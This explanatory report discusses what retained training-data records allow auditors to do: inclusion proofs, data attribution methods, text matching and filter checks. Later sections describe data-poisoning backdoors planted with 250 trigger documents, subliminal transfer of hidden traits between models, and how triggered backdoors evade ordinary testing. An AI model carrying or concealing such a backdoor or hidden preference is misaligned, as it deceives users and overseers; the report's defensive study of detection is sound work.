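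An inclusion proof is practically impossible to forge, and it works as well for an obscure novel that left no trace in the weights as for a famous one. A membership test, by contrast, may miss 95% of the books a developer used. Documents have also been more useful in court so far. Ertan and colleagues note that the 2025 fair use ruling on Anthropic relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model.

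Unlike an inclusion proof, a passage recovered from the model doesn't depend on what the developer put in the manifest. If a developer produced a valid exclusion proof for a novel and its model then reproduced three chapters, the auditor would know that the manifest was incomplete or that the text had come in under another entry. Auditors could routinely check for such contradictions by trying to recover passages from well-known books missing from the manifest. This would catch only careless or large-scale omissions, because most books leave too little trace in the model.

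All of these tests also require access to the model. Many commercial services don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate a loss, and developers regularly withdraw old models. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface by the end of November 2025, less than three months after Ahmed and colleagues finished their experiments. A custodian that holds a developer's manifest should therefore also hold the final weights and the software needed to run them.

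## Tracing a model's behaviour to its data when the text is missing

When a model reproduces a long passage, an investigator can be confident that the developer trained on it, but this doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does. If a bank's chatbot started recommending a fraudulent investment scheme, the developer would want to find any training documents that caused this and remove them before training the next model. Researchers call the search for such documents *data attribution*. Nearly all of their methods require the text itself, so a developer that destroys its processed corpus usually can no longer use them.

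### The same model without the document

Researchers say that a document caused a behaviour if the model would have behaved differently had the developer left the document out and changed nothing else. To measure the difference, they express the behaviour as a number, such as the model's total loss on a set of test questions (*Concept Influence*, 2026).

The most direct way to test whether a document caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without it. But two runs on identical data produce different models if the starting weights or the order of the data differ, so a change in behaviour might not be caused by removing the document. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore holds every random choice fixed. It leaves the document in its place in the batch and multiplies its loss by zero, so the document doesn't affect the weights. An auditor can repeat this only if the developer kept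 the seed and the code as well as the text.

Retraining a large model for every suspect document would cost far too much, but researchers retrain small ones without whole groups of documents. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that had a certain property. In one case they removed sentences in which a word such as "anymore" depends on a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". The largest original model chose the grammatical sentence in 86% of test pairs. The retrained model did so in 54%, barely better than guessing, so the original had learned the skill from the removed sentences.

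Facts were harder to remove. The team deleted sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. Among facts that appear in Wikipedia often enough to learn, the share the model knew fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model evidently didn't need the obvious sources for most of its correct answers. An investigator who finds a document stating a false claim should therefore not assume that the model learned the claim from it.

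### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates the result of leaving an item out without retraining. For a training item z and a query q (the output under investigation), the formula is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the item's gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights, and ∇L(q) is the query's gradient. H, the *Hessian*, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. A positive result means the item helped the model predict the query.

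Suppose a model with a single weight is trained to predict 100 measurements that average 5. Training sets the weight to 5. One of the measurements is 9, and the query is a new measurement of 6. If the loss is half the squared error, each gradient is the weight minus the measurement, which gives −1 for the query and −4 for the 9. The curvature is 1, so the influence is −1 × 1 × −4 = 4. Dividing by the 100 items gives 0.040, the predicted increase in the query's loss if the 9 were left out. Retraining without the 9 moves the weight to 4.96 and raises the loss by 0.041.

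The estimate is much less reliable for a language model. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers usually stop earlier. H is also too large to compute, with about 49 billion billion entries for a model with seven billion weights, so researchers replace it with rough approximations.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three of these approximations on behaviours whose source they had already confirmed by retraining. For each query, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the relevant property. The best result was 86%, for a pattern in sentences that begin with "there are", and the best result for facts was 35%. In the Wikipedia model, two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France. For one grammatical pattern, a keyword search found the right sentences every time, while the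 best influence method reached 30%.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that repetition in the data is another problem. If ten websites carry the same false claim, removing any one of them changes little because the other nine remain, so each page can get a low score even though together they caused the behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effects of actually removing or reweighting the data. For now, a high score is a reason to read a document but poor evidence against its author.

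### MAGIC and its cost

*MAGIC* computes influence exactly by working backwards through the training run. At each step, it loads the model's saved state and the batch it was trained on next, then calculates how much each item in that batch affected the final result. Adding up each item's contributions across the steps gives its influence on one query.

To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data and retrained the model, repeating this with other random subsets. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a small image-recognition model and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with two billion weights. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 for the image model and did no better than chance for the language model. The predictions get worse as more data is removed, because the method assumes that the effect of removing data is linear.

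Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to share that computation among many queries. They first retested *MAGIC* in full and got correlations of 0.91 for images and 0.995 for a small language model. With 500 queries and 50 backward passes, their best technique scored 0.34 and 0.39. It outperformed the alternatives they tried but lost most of *MAGIC*'s accuracy.

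All of these language-model tests involved fine-tuning, in one case on only 2,048 examples. At the same ratio of answering cost to training cost, answering one question about a $1 million training run would cost $3 million to $5 million. A developer might pay that after a serious accident, but only if it still had every training batch.

### A record that could replace the text

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a record that a developer could make during training and use after deleting the data. The developer assigns a random number to every training item, then calculates how the finished weights would change if each item counted for slightly more or less, in proportion to its number. The developer repeats this with many sets of random numbers and stores the results as the *sketch*.

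An auditor can predict the effect of leaving out items 4,117 and 9,302 without their text, by combining the stored results with the random numbers for those two items. A short seed can generate the random numbers, so the auditor would need only the stored results, the seed and a manifest that links each item's position to a title to predict how the model would behave without a particular author's books.

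Gunn tested this on a tiny model that learns to generate names. Using 500 sets of random numbers, he predicted how well the model would have handled the name "max" if the training list had contained no names with an "x". Five hundred sets require at least 500 times as much computing as the training itself, so sketching a $1 million run would cost at least $500 million. Storage is a smaller problem, though the sketch for a model with seven billion weights would take at least 14 terabytes. Halving the error takes four times as many sets, so the effect of one document among billions would probably be too small to see. A company could more realistically sketch a $100 fine-tuning job, for about $50,000.

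### Looking up a model's words in an open corpus

Searching the training data for text that matches the model's output takes less computation. Outsiders can now do this in practice because a few developers publish their whole corpus. *Dolma* (2024) describes an early example, a corpus of three trillion tokens made for the first OLMo models.

OLMoTrace searches the data of later OLMo models, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain that it relies on an alphabetical list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows. For the corpus "the cat sat on the mat", the list would be:

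1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Suppose a model writes "the mat was red". Alphabetically, this belongs just after the sixth entry. The longest match has to be with a neighbouring entry, and comparing the two shows that "the mat" appears in the corpus but "the mat was" does not. Finding the right place in a corpus of trillions of tokens takes only about 40 steps.

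The program repeats this from every position in the model's answer. It keeps the longest and rarest matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. Processing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average. The index is stored on 40 terabytes of fast disks.

In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the program found web pages with the same words. Liu and colleagues warn that such matches are not evidence that those pages caused the output. Many pages may contain a common phrase, and the model could have learned the fact from a page that worded it differently. The search also fails when a model changes the wording slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code broke the matches into short fragments,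 which many unrelated files also contain.

### What each surviving record allows

The table assumes that the final weights survive. Retraining and *MAGIC* also need the code, the seed and the starting weights. The sketch must have been made during the training run.

| Method | Full processed corpus | 1% random sample | Manifest with hashes | Datasheet only | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without an item | Possible, for the cost of a run | Not possible | Needs a matching copy of nearly every item | Not possible | Not possible |
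| *MAGIC* | Possible, for three to five runs per query | Not possible | Needs a matching copy of nearly every item | Not possible | Not possible |
| Influence functions | Can score every item | Can score the sampled items | Can score items with a matching copy | Can score a suspect text, but not show that the developer used it | Same as datasheet only |
| Text matching | Finds every exact match | Finds about 1% of matching documents | Finds matches in recovered copies | Can search any public datasets it names | Can search only the open web |
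| Gunn's sketch | Works for any item | Works for sampled items if their positions are known | Works for any listed item | Not possible | Not possible |

A manifest with hashes is not enough for any of these methods except the sketch. A gradient depends on the words of a text, so nobody can calculate it from a 32-byte hash. The investigator can score or search an item only if a matching copy turns up elsewhere.

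However, the surviving copies are a biased sample of what the developer used. Popular pages are easy to find again, but private conversations and the developer's own scans usually aren't. Someone who planted a harmful page could also have taken it down after the crawl.

Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of five million sentences to reduce computation, which suggests that a sample can be enough to study a common grammatical pattern. But to study facts, they added all the relevant sentences to the sample, because they already knew which ones they wanted. A developer choosing a random sample before deletion doesn't know what an investigator will ask, and would lose most of the sentences about any particular fact.

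If the developer kept complete segments of the run with their checkpoints, as an audit of the training might require, an auditor could also retrain one segment without a suspect document and compare the result with the saved checkpoint. This would show the document's immediate effect but not whether the effect lasted until the end of training.

### A behaviour planted with 250 documents

*Data poisoning* means planting documents in a training corpus to change how a model behaves. An attacker can do this by putting pages on the web for developers to collect. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish only when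 a prompt contained the trigger, a kind of behaviour called a *backdoor*.

Adding 250 malicious documents to the training data was enough to poison models of every size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Adding 100 was not enough. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

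Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the experiments don't show that 250 documents in the initial training data could implant something more complicated. But the figure of 250 can help a developer decide how much data to keep. If the developer keeps each document independently with probability s, the chance of keeping at least one of the 250 is 1 − (1 − s)²⁵⁰.

| Share of documents kept | Chance of keeping at least one | Chance of keeping at least two |
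|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 3% |
| 1% | 92% | 71% |
| 3% | Over 99.9% | Over 99% |

These chances don't depend on the size of the corpus, but a larger corpus makes the documents harder to find. A 1% sample of the 3.15 billion web documents in the final Olmo 3 mix would contain about 31 million. Investigators who know the trigger can search for it. Otherwise they have to look for something odd, such as the same strange phrase in two unrelated documents, which they can find only if the sample includes at least two of the documents that contain it.

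A manifest complements the sample well. Once investigators have found one poisoned document, they can use the website and download time in its manifest entry to look for other entries from the same site or week. They might identify most of the 250 this way without reading them. A datasheet that describes the source as "publicly available web pages" would be useless for this.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

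Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an odd effect of this practice, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their method. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The researchers then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gives an answer like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

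Researchers still disagree about when this happens. The same 2026 paper argues that it is a side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different kinds of model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites later work that used ordinary language to pass a trait between models of different designs. That work suggests the earlier failures were partly due to using numbers.

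In these cases, an auditor could read the entire training text and learn almost nothing. Cloud and colleagues discarded 23 to 38% of the numbers for breaking the format rules, and the remaining data never mentioned cats, so a keyword search would find nothing. The useful record is which model generated the data. It must include the exact version and the instructions, because the same model with a different instruction would have produced lists that look just as harmless.

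With that record and a copy of the teacher, an auditor could question the teacher directly. The auditor could also repeat the experiment even if the developer had deleted the numbers, because the teacher can generate more from the same prompts. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compares such data with a control set that the unmodified model generates from the same prompts. If a student trained on the teacher's numbers develops the trait and one trained on the control set doesn't, the teacher is the likely source.

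The auditor should test for more than the teacher's known traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. A teacher that favours emerald, for example, might make the student favour a different colour.

In the EU's public summary, developers must already name the models that generated their synthetic data. For tracing a model's behaviour, those names could be more useful than terabytes of text, although a name such as "GPT-4.1" does not specify the version or the instructions the model was given.

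### Checking that dangerous documents were left out

Some developers say they make models safer by removing certain documents before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text related to biological weapons. The study trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some with the full data and some with that text filtered out.

The filter looked for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", which another model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. The strictest version of the filter removed all the others. A milder version sent some of them to a second program, which judged whether the content was actually dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

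The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder of two tests of the relevant biology, and the team saw no loss of other abilities. The models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. But they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

The safety claim here is about what the corpus did not contain. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering their data, but none explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. If a developer deletes the corpus, nobody can run a better filter on it later.

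An exclusion proof can show that one particular paper is absent, but not that a whole subject is. To check a subject, an auditor needs the filter's code, its list of terms, and a random sample of the documents that passed the filter. If the auditor scans a 1% sample and finds no dangerous documents, they can be 95% confident that the corpus contained fewer than about 300. With a 0.1% sample, the limit rises to about 3,000. Both figures assume that the auditor's software detects every dangerous document it scans.

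Hashes are enough for a simpler check. If the developer logged a hash of every document it removed, an auditor can compare the log with the manifest of the final corpus. Any hash on both lists belongs to a document that got back in, perhaps through another dataset. This check would miss a copy that differed even slightly. Keeping the removed documents would allow a more thorough comparison, but the collection would help anyone who wanted to build a weapon, so only a very secure custodian should hold it.

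### Testing the model instead

One objection is that safety depends on what a model does, which anyone with access to the model can test directly. On this view, a model is dangerous if it can answer questions about dangerous viruses, and the filter's log hardly matters either way.

When the tester knows what to look for and can phrase it as a question, testing a model generally gives better evidence of what it knows than any record of its training data. For example, *Deep Ignorance* first removed test questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because always picking the longest answer on the original test scored 46%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. It then fine-tuned the models on biology papers to see whether the knowledge came back. The knowledge returned much sooner in models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it than in models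 whose training data had been filtered. Each attempt took only about 17 hours on two processors.

Testing is much weaker against a backdoor. The poisoned models in Souly and colleagues' experiments behaved normally unless a prompt contained the trigger, so ordinary tests could miss the problem. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁵ possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 30 years. A sample of the training data would give the tester some candidate triggers. Hidden preferences are similarly hard to find, since a tester who asks only about animals won't notice that a model favours one political party.

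A test also can't show where a behaviour came from. If someone discovers the trigger, the developer can train the model to ignore it. But to keep the same documents out of the next model's training data, or to find out who planted them, the developer needs to know which websites they came from and when it downloaded them.
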